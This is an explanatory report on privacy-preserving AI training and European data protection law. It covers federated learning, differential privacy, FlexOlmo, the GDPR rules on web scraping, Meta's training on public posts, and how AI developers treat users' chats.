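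The change made training faster and more private. For a Japanese model, the old system ran for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones, because many phones were never selected or dropped out partway. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. With more phones to choose from, Google could select each one less often, which uses up less of the privacy budget. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model trained with a third of the previous privacy budget did not change typing speed. The largest model Google has trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

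### Apple's votes on synthetic emails

Apple wanted its email summaries to work well on the kinds of messages people really receive, without collecting any. Apple describes this method:

1. A language model writes many synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. Apple converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to some phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
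3. Each phone computes embeddings for a few recent real emails and finds the closest synthetic one.
4. The phone sends a noisy vote for that synthetic email. Apple learns which candidates are popular overall, but not how any one phone voted.
5. Apple uses the winners to train or test its models, or makes variations on them, such as football in place of tennis, for another round.

A simplified version shows how noise can hide each phone's vote and still allow a useful count. Suppose each phone answers "is the tennis email the closest?" truthfully three times in four and gives the opposite answer otherwise. A phone is then three times as likely to answer yes if the truth is yes as if it is no, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1. If the true answer is yes on 2,000 of 10,000 phones, Apple should receive about 3,500 yeses, from which it can estimate the true number as 2,000, give or take about 90. With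 100 phones and 20 true yeses, the estimate would be 20, give or take 9. Privacy is the same in both cases, but the estimate from 100 phones is barely useful.

Apple learns which subjects are common in people's mail, but not the wording or facts of their messages. A message about Crohn's disease might add a vote for a synthetic email about a medical appointment. These votes help Apple choose better examples for a narrow feature, but they don't give a general model the knowledge in people's mail.

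### FlexOlmo: separate parts for separate owners

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, designed FlexOlmo for a few large data owners instead of millions of phones. Its model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each owner copies the public expert and trains the copy on its own data while the rest of the model stays fixed. The owner then shares the trained expert and a small part of the router, but not the data. Because every expert was trained alongside the same public model, the experts can be combined without joint training. If an owner later withdraws, its expert can be removed, which also removes the influence of its data.

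The full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters and was trained on public web text and seven other collections, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the overall averages they list rise by 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4. Mathematics improved most, from 8.2 to 48.5. In a smaller comparison, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, against 51.5 for a model trained on all the data at once using about twice the computing power.

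The researchers simulated the owners' private data using collections they already had. An expert can also leak what it learned. When the researchers prompted models with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, they extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data, and 0.1% from a model not trained on it. Leaking 70 documents in 10,000 may not matter for textbook exercises, but it would be a serious breach for hospital records. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy, but this would bring back the losses seen in VaultGemma.

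Several projects try to fix FlexOlmo's weaknesses. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some full-size experts with compressed ones and reports similar or better results on most tests with a third of the memory. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router reveals the average embedding of an owner's private data, and mixes in public examples to obscure it. *DistMoE* (2026) found that FlexOlmo's router doesn't choose experts well across all subjects.

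### Who can use these techniques

One view is that these methods mainly help companies that already run huge numbers of devices. Adding noise works well only with many users, as the tennis example shows, and Google's Gboard team found it hard to keep quality up when few people took part. A start-up can copy the algorithm, but it can't run it on phones without an app or operating system that people already use. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Apple and Meta among the organisations with working systems. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes an earlier Apple system that ran across hundreds of millions of users.

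The opposite view is that the techniques open up data that no technology company holds. Much of the tooling is free. Google has released VaultGemma's parameters and a library for private training, which Balle and McKenna (2025) present in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. Anyone with access to a language model can try a voting method like Apple's on records they already hold. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a general version that needs only the ability to send requests to a model. Groups of hospitals have used federated learning on medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud. The computing need not be prohibitive either. The Allen Institute trained FlexOlmo's public model on a trillion tokens in three days with 512 Nvidia H100 chips, and each data owner's share of the training was 50 billion tokens. At the same speed per chip, a server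 with eight chips would need about ten days for one owner's share, or somewhat longer because the fixed public expert has to run too.

Which view is right depends on where the data is. The first is much stronger for text on phones, since nobody else can reach the devices. A hospital or bank can choose a partner to train on its records, including a small developer. But a single hospital has far fewer patients than Gboard has users, so its model would lose more quality for the same privacy, and the hospital can still refuse to take part.

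Neither group has shown that these methods can supply a general assistant with private knowledge on a large scale. For now, companies with many devices use them to improve keyboards and email summaries. That could change if Google's sealed servers can train much larger models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues think this may require graphics processors inside the sealed environments and faster communication between machines. If Google manages both, it could train a large model on text from millions of phones. Few other companies have access to enough phones to do the same.

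## Scraping personal data from the public web under European law

Any developer can copy the public web with a crawler, without needing millions of phones or sealed processors. In Europe the difficulty is legal, because much of the text on it is personal data.

### Why a public post is still personal data

The GDPR has no general exception for information that anyone can read, and it still covers posts written under a nickname if someone could identify the writer by means they are reasonably likely to use. For example, people with bowel disease might compare treatments under nicknames on an open Polish forum. One user, ania82, never gives her name but mentions her age, her small town and the hospital that operated on her, and a neighbour could recognise her from that. She also writes about her brother, who has the same illness, so her posts contain his personal data too.

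A web crawl mixes personal posts with recipes and football results. The EDPB, the board of Europe's privacy regulators, holds that the GDPR still applies to the personal part of a mixed dataset, though it concedes that a developer may find that part hard to identify. If a contractor scrapes on the developer's instructions, the developer is normally still the controller, the party legally responsible for the processing. If the developer downloads a dataset that another organisation scraped earlier, each is responsible for its own use.

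### Finding a legal ground

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. A scraper has no contract with the people whose data it collects and no practical way to ask their permission, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat silence as consent. Posting on a public page is not consent to scraping either, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

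Private developers therefore rely mostly on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground, final since November, set out three conditions. A developer must meet all of them, and should document its reasoning before it collects anything:

1. The developer, or someone else, is pursuing a legitimate interest.
2. Pursuing it requires processing the personal data.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence.

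### The test applied to the forum

A developer that wants its assistant to handle health questions in everyday Polish, and plans to copy a whole forum for training, can easily establish a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB has already accepted building a conversational assistant as an example. A developer that can't yet say how people will use a general-purpose model may instead describe the aim of the project, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

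Necessity is harder to show. The developer has to explain why no less intrusive method would work equally well, and Polish textbooks and patient leaflets contain the facts about bowel disease without patients' personal data. Its best reply is that patients write differently, so a model trained on leaflets may misunderstand someone who describes cramps in slang. That might justify collecting some posts, but hardly the nicknames, towns and dates. The EDPB also suggests pseudonymised data (in which substitutes replace names) and synthetic data as less intrusive options. Before training, developers and regulators can rarely prove whether synthetic slang would give a worse model.

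Balancing depends heavily on what the forum's users could expect. The EDPB thinks users can reasonably expect AI developers to copy their posts if the site is open, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells users that others may copy what they post. It thinks they can't reasonably expect this if the site blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and states that it doesn't allow AI training. Many forums presumably fall in between, because they are open to everyone but don't mention AI, and some of their posts predate chatbots.

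The developer must also weigh the possible harms. A model might repeat a health detail to a stranger, or someone might use a model with web search to identify a person who wrote under a nickname. Patients who learn that companies copy the forum may stop writing frankly, which the EDPB calls a chilling effect. Safeguards can shift the balance, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The developer could replace nicknames with placeholders, leave out posts before a certain date, publish a list of the sites it scrapes and let people opt out in advance.

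In one EDPB example, a company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator, with no extra protection against misuse, fails the test. In another, a text developer would generally pass if it used only freely accessible pages that people had clearly chosen to make public, respected copyright objections, limited memorisation, named its sources and helped people exercise their rights.

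### Health data, deliberate and accidental

A developer that passed all three parts would still need one of the exceptions in Article 9 to copy this forum, because health data is special category data. One exception is explicit consent, which a scraper has no practical way to get. Another covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the EU's Court of Justice read it narrowly in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The person must have knowingly chosen to open the information to an unlimited number of people. Although the forum is open, Ania82 may have thought she was writing only to fellow patients, and she couldn't make that choice for her brother.

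For sensitive data that a crawler picks up by accident, the EDPB borrows from a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*. The court held that the ban binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a result, and needn't check the whole web beforehand. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to AI training if four conditions hold:

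1. The processing has relevant similarities with a search engine's.
2. The sensitive data is incidental and residual, and the developer did not set out to collect it.
3. The developer could not, or could hardly, tell in advance whether the data was there.
4. The developer does what is in its power to keep the data from spreading.

A developer that chooses to scrape a bowel-disease forum can't claim that the health data it collects is incidental or hard to foresee. A developer whose broad crawl of Polish pages picks up one remark about Crohn's disease on a football forum might be able to. Narrow targeting helps a developer show necessity, but it undermines this claim when the target is a health site.

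To do what is in its power, the developer must filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any that slips through as soon as it finds it, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and keep checking the model's outputs after release. If a person plausibly claims that a record concerns her health, the developer should delete it from the dataset.

The comparison with search engines is strained because a developer that receives a complaint after training cannot remove a link, as a search engine can. The EDPB leaves each developer to argue that its own case is similar, and stresses that this is not a general exemption.

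### Collecting less and telling people

The GDPR's minimisation principle allows large datasets, but only with the personal data their purpose requires. The EDPB wants developers to set precise collection criteria in advance and to consider synthetic data. They should also exclude whole groups of sites, such as social networks used mainly by minors and sites that by their nature hold sensitive information. The bowel-disease forum would be on that list, as would sites that clearly refuse scraping through robots.txt, CAPTCHA tests or logins. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, concludes that ignoring robots.txt now has consequences under the GDPR as well as under copyright law or a site's terms.

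During and after collection, developers should filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers. A program can easily spot an 11-digit Polish identity number, but it is much harder to detect that "the pharmacist on our square has a stoma" reveals health information about an identifiable person.

Normally a controller must also tell people that it has their data. The exception is when contacting them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB warns companies against relying on it routinely. It contrasts two cases:

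- A developer has collected 20 years of posts from forums and social media, with no direct identifiers. It need not contact each person.
- A developer fine-tunes a model on the recent discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, whose names and email addresses it holds. It must write to them.

A developer excused from notifying people individually must still publish a general notice. It should state the categories of data, the legal ground and the sources, ideally with a searchable list of the domain names and collection dates. The bowel-disease forum is closer to the case of the old posts, but ania82 would have to find the developer's website and think to search it.

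The consultation on these scraping guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, and Reed Smith doesn't expect a final version before the end of the year. EPIC, an American privacy group, has urged the EDPB to go further.

### Objecting before and after training

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object for reasons connected with their particular situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override those reasons. The effect of stopping depends on when the person objects.

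The developer can exclude ania82's posts before collection. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join without needing a legal reason. But to join, she would have to tell the developer which nickname is hers, which would reveal the link between her name and her illness that she had kept off the forum. She would have to do this with every developer, and the list wouldn't exclude other users' posts that quote her.

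Between collection and training, the developer can search the dataset and delete her posts. If it has already replaced nicknames with placeholders, it may no longer be able to find her posts, so a measure that protects her privacy can make it harder to act on her objection. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests.

The EDPB accepts that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. A developer can block certain outputs with a filter, but this hides the information without changing the model's parameters. It can retrain the model without one person's posts, though it is hard to imagine a developer repeating a training run for one person. Or it can leave the posts out of the next model. The EDPB hopes that "unlearning" methods will one day guarantee deletion. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026)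 calls the EDPB unusually candid about the difficulty of deletion and about how little a scraper may know of what it has collected.

The right to object is therefore most useful before collection, when people are least likely to know about the scraping.

### When the model itself is personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the dataset. At the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out a common position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The board declined to treat models trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering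 all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data.

A developer therefore needs evidence, such as the results of extraction attacks. Differential privacy would help, and a regulator might want to see results like Google's finding of no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma. A policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi told Euronews (2024) that such a fine distinction was unrealistic, and worried that national regulators would each apply it differently. The industry association CCIA also wanted more legal clarity.

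The opinion distinguishes three situations in which a developer trained a model unlawfully:

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
| --- | --- |
| The same company uses the model, which still contains personal data | The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful |
| Another company uses the model, which still contains personal data | That company should have checked, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer trained the model lawfully |
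| The developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect it. New personal data, such as users' prompts, is still covered |

Regulators can fine a developer for unlawful training in all of these cases. They can also order it to delete part of the dataset, retrain the model or, at the extreme, erase the model entirely. A developer that scraped unlawfully and then made its model anonymous could still keep the benefit of the scraping, and might treat any fine as a business expense. But forcing it to destroy a model from which nobody can recover personal data would do little for the people in the dataset.

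### Italy against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the only European regulator to have fined OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch. Before the fine, it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, offered an opt-out from training and added an age check.

The Garante continued its investigation and on 2 November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had informed users poorly, lacked age checks and failed to notify the regulator of a data breach.

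The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's order fining OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the judge decided only who had the power to impose the penalty. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it is based. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, almost nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that the alleged breaches predated this recognition, but the court held that any case still open when it took place had to move to Ireland.

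The court never considered whether OpenAI had a lawful ground for training. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question.

Other European authorities opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators have published a lot of guidance in the meantime. The Dutch authority found in 2025 that most generative AI models fell short under current scraping practices, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026).

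Even so, informal pressure has changed what companies do. OpenAI made quick concessions in 2023, and the Irish regulator got Meta to pause training on its European users' posts for nearly a year. Companies without an EU base are more exposed because the one-stop shop doesn't cover them, so any national authority may act against them. Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in force when the OpenAI fine was overturned.

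### Rewriting the GDPR for AI

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed setting the legal basis in statute, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would recognise developing and running AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and offer an unconditional right to object. People could then object without giving reasons, and developers couldn't override the objection by citing compelling grounds. The Commission also proposed an exception for stray special category data and a narrower definition of personal data.

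National governments in the Council of the EU were unconvinced. In comments to the Council in March 2026, Latvia wrote that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. A compromise text of 15 April rejected Article 88c, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

It lasted about six months. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and on 21 October the governments agreed on a mandate that brings the article back as Article 88 bis. The May column below is based on *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), and the October column is based on *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

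| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council mandate, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c | Only in a recital, an explanatory passage | Article 88 bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary | Ordinary, whatever the legal ground |
| Stray sensitive data | New exception, with safeguards | Only if "incidental and residual" | Only if incidental. Delete it, or keep it out of outputs |
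| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

The mandate is only a negotiating position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's reported objections included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookies, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on AI training.

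*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that writing legitimate interest into the law would remove doubts that have held back European developers, although it warns that other parts of the package could create new ones. In a joint opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor call the article unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interest as a possible ground. Barczentewicz replies that Opinion 28/2024 left the hard questions to the discretion of national regulators. He has a point, because such opinions aren't binding and courts generally won't review them. But a statute that keeps the balancing test would leave regulators most of that discretion.

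The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the mandate a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would presume that AI companies' interests prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. Cornelißen, however, argues that the balancing test remains because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to. On that reading, noyb's claim that processing for AI would become automatically lawful goes too far, though a regulator might hesitate to rule against an interest that the law names.

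noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the added safeguards change little. Anyone whose posts a company scrapes on the basis of legitimate interest can already object under Article 21. Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, described the Commission's plan as a bargain in which developers got a clear legal ground and the public got an unconditional right to object. The October text restores the developers' half only. noyb also expects the largest companies to gain most because they hold the most data, an argument that fits their own users' data better than pages anyone can copy.

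Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is more concerned about the definition of personal data. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a 78-page paper in which he welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's new definition, warns that attempts to revive it continue, and argues that the definition would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Barczentewicz counters that asking whether the actual holder of the data can identify someone only follows the Court of Justice's rulings. The EDPB partly agrees, and Malta's regulator, the IDPC, says in its notice of the board's July guidelines on anonymisation that the answer may vary from one entity to another.

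Under the Council's substitute rule, pseudonymised data is not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A developer might buy a copy of the Polish forum with every nickname replaced and claim that the GDPR no longer applies. The claim would be weak as long as the forum stayed online, because anyone could paste one of ania82's sentences into a search engine and find the original post.

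The October text would not permit deliberate scraping of the forum, because the forum's health data would not be incidental. Broad crawls would benefit more, because developers could rely on a written exception for stray sensitive data instead of having to argue that training a model resembles running a search engine. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Marina Kaljurand, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, has already objected to AI-specific permissions for sensitive data on the same ground as Latvia.

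## A company's own users: posts, chats and private messages

A developer that scrapes the Polish bowel-disease forum has to get past the site's defences, and it has no easy way to tell ania82 that it holds her posts. The company that runs the forum already stores the posts and can notify her at the email address she signed up with. Developers use the term first-party data for data that a company receives from the users of its own services.

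The GDPR still requires a company to have a legal ground for training on its own users' data, but a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA test can't stop it from reading its own servers. It can rewrite its privacy policy to allow training, even on posts written years earlier. It can also write to every user beforehand and offer a form for objecting, and it can act on objections because it knows which posts belong to which account. A new privacy policy doesn't make the training lawful by itself, but advance notice and a working form count in the company's favour when a court weighs its interests against its users'.

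A company like Meta holds public posts, conversations with its assistant, and private messages between people. European authorities have let it train on the posts, but Ireland's regulator has rejected training on private messages.

### Meta's plan for public posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on what European adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The regulator and consumer groups raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan that month. The regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024.

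Meta revised its plan after the opinion and set a new start date of 27 May 2025. Hamburg's data protection authority listed the material in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). It covers everything public on adults' profiles, however old, including posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, but not private posts.

At the Irish regulator's request, Meta notified all users, gave them more time, simplified the objection form, made it work inside the apps and added steps to remove identifying details from the data, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The regulator did not forbid the training, but it told Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. In its annual report for 2025, it still described its dealings with Meta over the training as ongoing, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025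 Annual Report*.

The Irish regulator usually works with the large companies this way. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss a product with the regulator before launching it. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, counts about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and reports that transparency problems came up in 72% of the decisions. The regulator insists that a company must inform people before it uses their data, and that explaining afterwards doesn't make up for failing to do so.

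Early talks with the regulator suit AI training because a person's data is hard to remove from a finished model. But they rarely end in a published, reasoned decision that a user could challenge. LinkedIn followed the same path as Meta. It told the regulator of its plans in March 2025, received recommendations, and was due to start training on European members' data that November (*DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025)). With X, the regulator instead opened a formal inquiry into whether the company could lawfully train its Grok models on Europeans' public posts (*Annual Report 2025* (2026)).

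### The Cologne ruling

Two weeks before Meta's start date, the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from using public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. In emergency proceedings, Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

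The court applied the legitimate interest test. It accepted that Meta had a real interest in building an assistant that understands regional customs. The consumer association had proposed using anonymised data, synthetic data, or only people's chats with Meta's own assistant. On necessity, the court found no reliable alternative that would work equally well. It also thought scraping would intrude much more on people's rights than Meta's plan, because Meta's safeguards wouldn't apply.

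The balancing was harder. The court expected little new harm, because anyone could already see the posts and find them through a search engine. But it held that users could reasonably expect AI training only for what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025. He also sharply distinguished improving an existing service, which users might expect, from developing a separate AI model that anyone can use.

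The court also allowed Meta to use many years of posts whose writers could not have expected the training, mainly because they could still object or make the posts private. An objection form could therefore make up for users not having expected the training, but a company can only offer one that works if it knows who its users are.

The objection form doesn't help people who appear in someone else's posts. If a woman announces publicly on Facebook that her brother is having a bowel operation, only she can object for her account, and he may not even use Facebook. Schools, nurseries and clubs have no objection form for their accounts. The court acknowledged both gaps but thought the likely consequences for the people affected were slight.

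The brother's operation is also health data. The court held that a user who publicly posts about her own illness has manifestly made it public, but she can't do that for her brother. To avoid finding the whole dataset unlawful, the court relied on *GC and Others*, the search engine judgment that the EDPB later used for scraping. On that reading, the ban on processing his health data takes effect only once he asks Meta to remove it, provided Meta wasn't looking for such data. The judges argued that applying the ban literally would make large-scale AI training impossible in Europe, and that the EU can't have wanted this because its AI Act is meant to give it a leading role in trustworthy AI. They conceded that the Court of Justice might have to settle the point in full proceedings.

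Verbraucherzentrale NRW also relied on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, which bars companies such as Meta from combining personal data from two of their main services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set isn't "combining", because Meta doesn't link one person's data on both services. It acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that the law was meant to stop platforms from exploiting the advantage of pooled data. A rival with only one service can't pool data this way, so the competition argument is probably stronger than the court's treatment of it suggests.

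heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the judgment is final but that the parties can still bring main proceedings. A second German court rejected another emergency application in August 2025 because the matter was no longer urgent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*. The Dutch foundation behind that application has since sued Meta for damages on behalf of German users (MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026)). Neither emergency ruling settled whether the training is lawful.

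### What the critics want

Before training began, noyb argued that Meta should ask for consent. It thought that if 10% of users agreed, Meta would have plenty of text to learn Europe's languages from. It also pointed out that companies with no social network, such as OpenAI and Mistral, had built better models than Meta's, which casts doubt on the claim that Meta needs its users' posts. Because Meta had released models for anyone to download, it could hardly recall one that contained a person's data.

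Three months later noyb (2025) published a survey it had commissioned from Gallup. Of 1,000 German users of Meta's services, only 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. About 27% had never heard of the plan, and around 40% remembered a notice from Meta.

The survey supports noyb's case on the objection form better than the rest of its case. The legal test is what people can reasonably expect, not what they would like, and 73% had heard of the plan. But the Cologne court judged Meta's notices by their wording, and it is hard to call an objection form effective for people who don't remember being told about it. The 7% is also below the 10% that noyb had suggested would be enough, though across the 274 million EU users that noyb counts, it would still be about 19 million people. That is probably plenty for German or French but may not be for Maltese, which matters because Meta's stated aim was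 to learn regional customs.

### Conversations with an assistant

Verbraucherzentrale NRW challenged only the use of public posts, so the Cologne court did not rule on Meta's use of people's chats with its assistant. Chats are often more revealing than posts. The patient with Crohn's disease might mention her diagnosis on a forum, but in a chat she may also describe how she copes at work and what she is afraid of, and upload a photo of her test results.

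King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from six American developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, and concluded that all six train on individual users' chats by default. The details were often scattered across documents, and the researchers needed six for OpenAI alone. The table leaves out Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training.

| Company | Trains on individuals' chats by default? | How a user can stop it | How long it keeps the chats |
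| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | A switch in the settings, for new chats only | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | The user chooses. King and colleagues count this as yes | The same setting | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turning that setting off | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers |
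| Meta | Yes | No clear route in its policy | As long as Meta says it needs them |
| Microsoft | Yes | An opt-out | For a limited time |

Meta's and Microsoft's terms and Google's retention periods date from May 2025, when King and colleagues collected them. The other entries are more recent.

Anthropic's terms have changed the most. Until September 2025 it trained on a chat only if the user had opted in. It then asked users to choose whether to allow training, and extended storage to five years for those who do. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* presents training as something users "choose to allow", while King and colleagues describe the change as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. People who answer the question have made a choice, unlike people who never open their settings, but how many say yes depends on how the company words the question and which answer it preselects.

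Google is also hard to classify because King and colleagues write in their text that it offered no clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists one. Google now links training to the Keep Activity setting, according to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*. The retention column also needs a caveat, because every developer in the study appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly to investigate abuse or check quality. Google kept chats for three years if its human reviewers had read them.

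Anthropic and OpenAI may train on some conversations even when a user has turned training off. Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage rules (Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*). Both companies may also train on conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's temporary chats and Anthropic's incognito chats are safer for a single sensitive question because neither company trains on them, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

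Microsoft excluded the most from training. King and colleagues found that it was the only one of the six companies to describe removing names, addresses and other specific identifiers from chats before training. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files and all chats by users it knew to be under 18. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and did not mention treating teenagers differently, so the researchers inferred that both probably trained on teenagers' chats.

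### Business customers

Organisations get better terms than consumers. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business, education or healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which lets software send requests to its models (OpenAI's *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*). Anthropic's 2025 change likewise applied only to consumer accounts. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business data out of training, and described a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default.

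But OpenAI turns on data sharing by default for its paying Plus and Pro subscribers as well as for free users, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The default depends on whether the customer is an organisation. A hospital would refuse to buy an assistant that learned from its records, and it has lawyers to read the contract, while an individual subscriber can't negotiate.

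Even business customers don't fully control their data. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and answers of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, for safety purposes. Keeping data for safety is separate from training on it, so a customer worried about leaks has reason to ask about both.

### How much the default matters

Suppose an assistant has 20 million users, and 5% of them ever change a privacy setting. The company can train on the chats of 19 million users if training is on by default, but only 1 million if it is off by default. The users' opinions about privacy are the same in both cases.

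The difference could matter most for small groups. If 30,000 of the users write in Icelandic, the company gets data from 28,500 of them with training on by default, and from 1,500 with it off. The 1,500 might also be unusual, since people who choose to share their data are probably keener on AI than other users. With training on by default, the company loses mostly privacy-minded users, so the rest resemble the whole group more closely.

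OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so a user who finds it after two years has left two years of chats available for training, unless she deletes them. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from her account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

Meta's case is an extreme version of the same arithmetic. If 7% of its users want to share their posts and the other 93% do nothing, an opt-out system gives Meta everyone's public posts. A low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that people agree. Having 19 times as many users also doesn't make a model 19 times better. If 1 million people share their chats and each has ten conversations a month, the company still receives 10 million conversations a month.

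### When the assistant can open other apps

King and colleagues studied chatbots that mostly had access to what users typed or uploaded. Assistants can now connect to email, calendars and cloud storage, and developers differ in how they treat data from these sources.

- OpenAI doesn't train its general models on data it reads directly from connected Google apps, even if the user allows training on chats (OpenAI's help page on connected Google apps).
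- Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected apps, but not what ends up copied into the conversation.
- Google includes data from connected apps in the activity it trains on, as long as Keep Activity is on.
- The French developer Mistral promises never to train on such data, on any plan (Mistral AI's *Do you use my Connectors data for training?*).

Notebookcheck lists exceptions to OpenAI's rule. OpenAI may train on app content if the user pastes or uploads it, if she rates the conversation, or if ChatGPT repeats it in an answer. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT what her sister wrote about a hospital appointment, a good answer will include what the sister wrote, and OpenAI may then train on it.

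Companies are set to receive more of this data. In September 2026, Meta launched agents that can shop for people and analyse their banking data and health information. Meta promises that even it will not be able to access that information, but Hutchinson (2026) doubts in *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* that the company will easily win people's trust after its past misuse of data.

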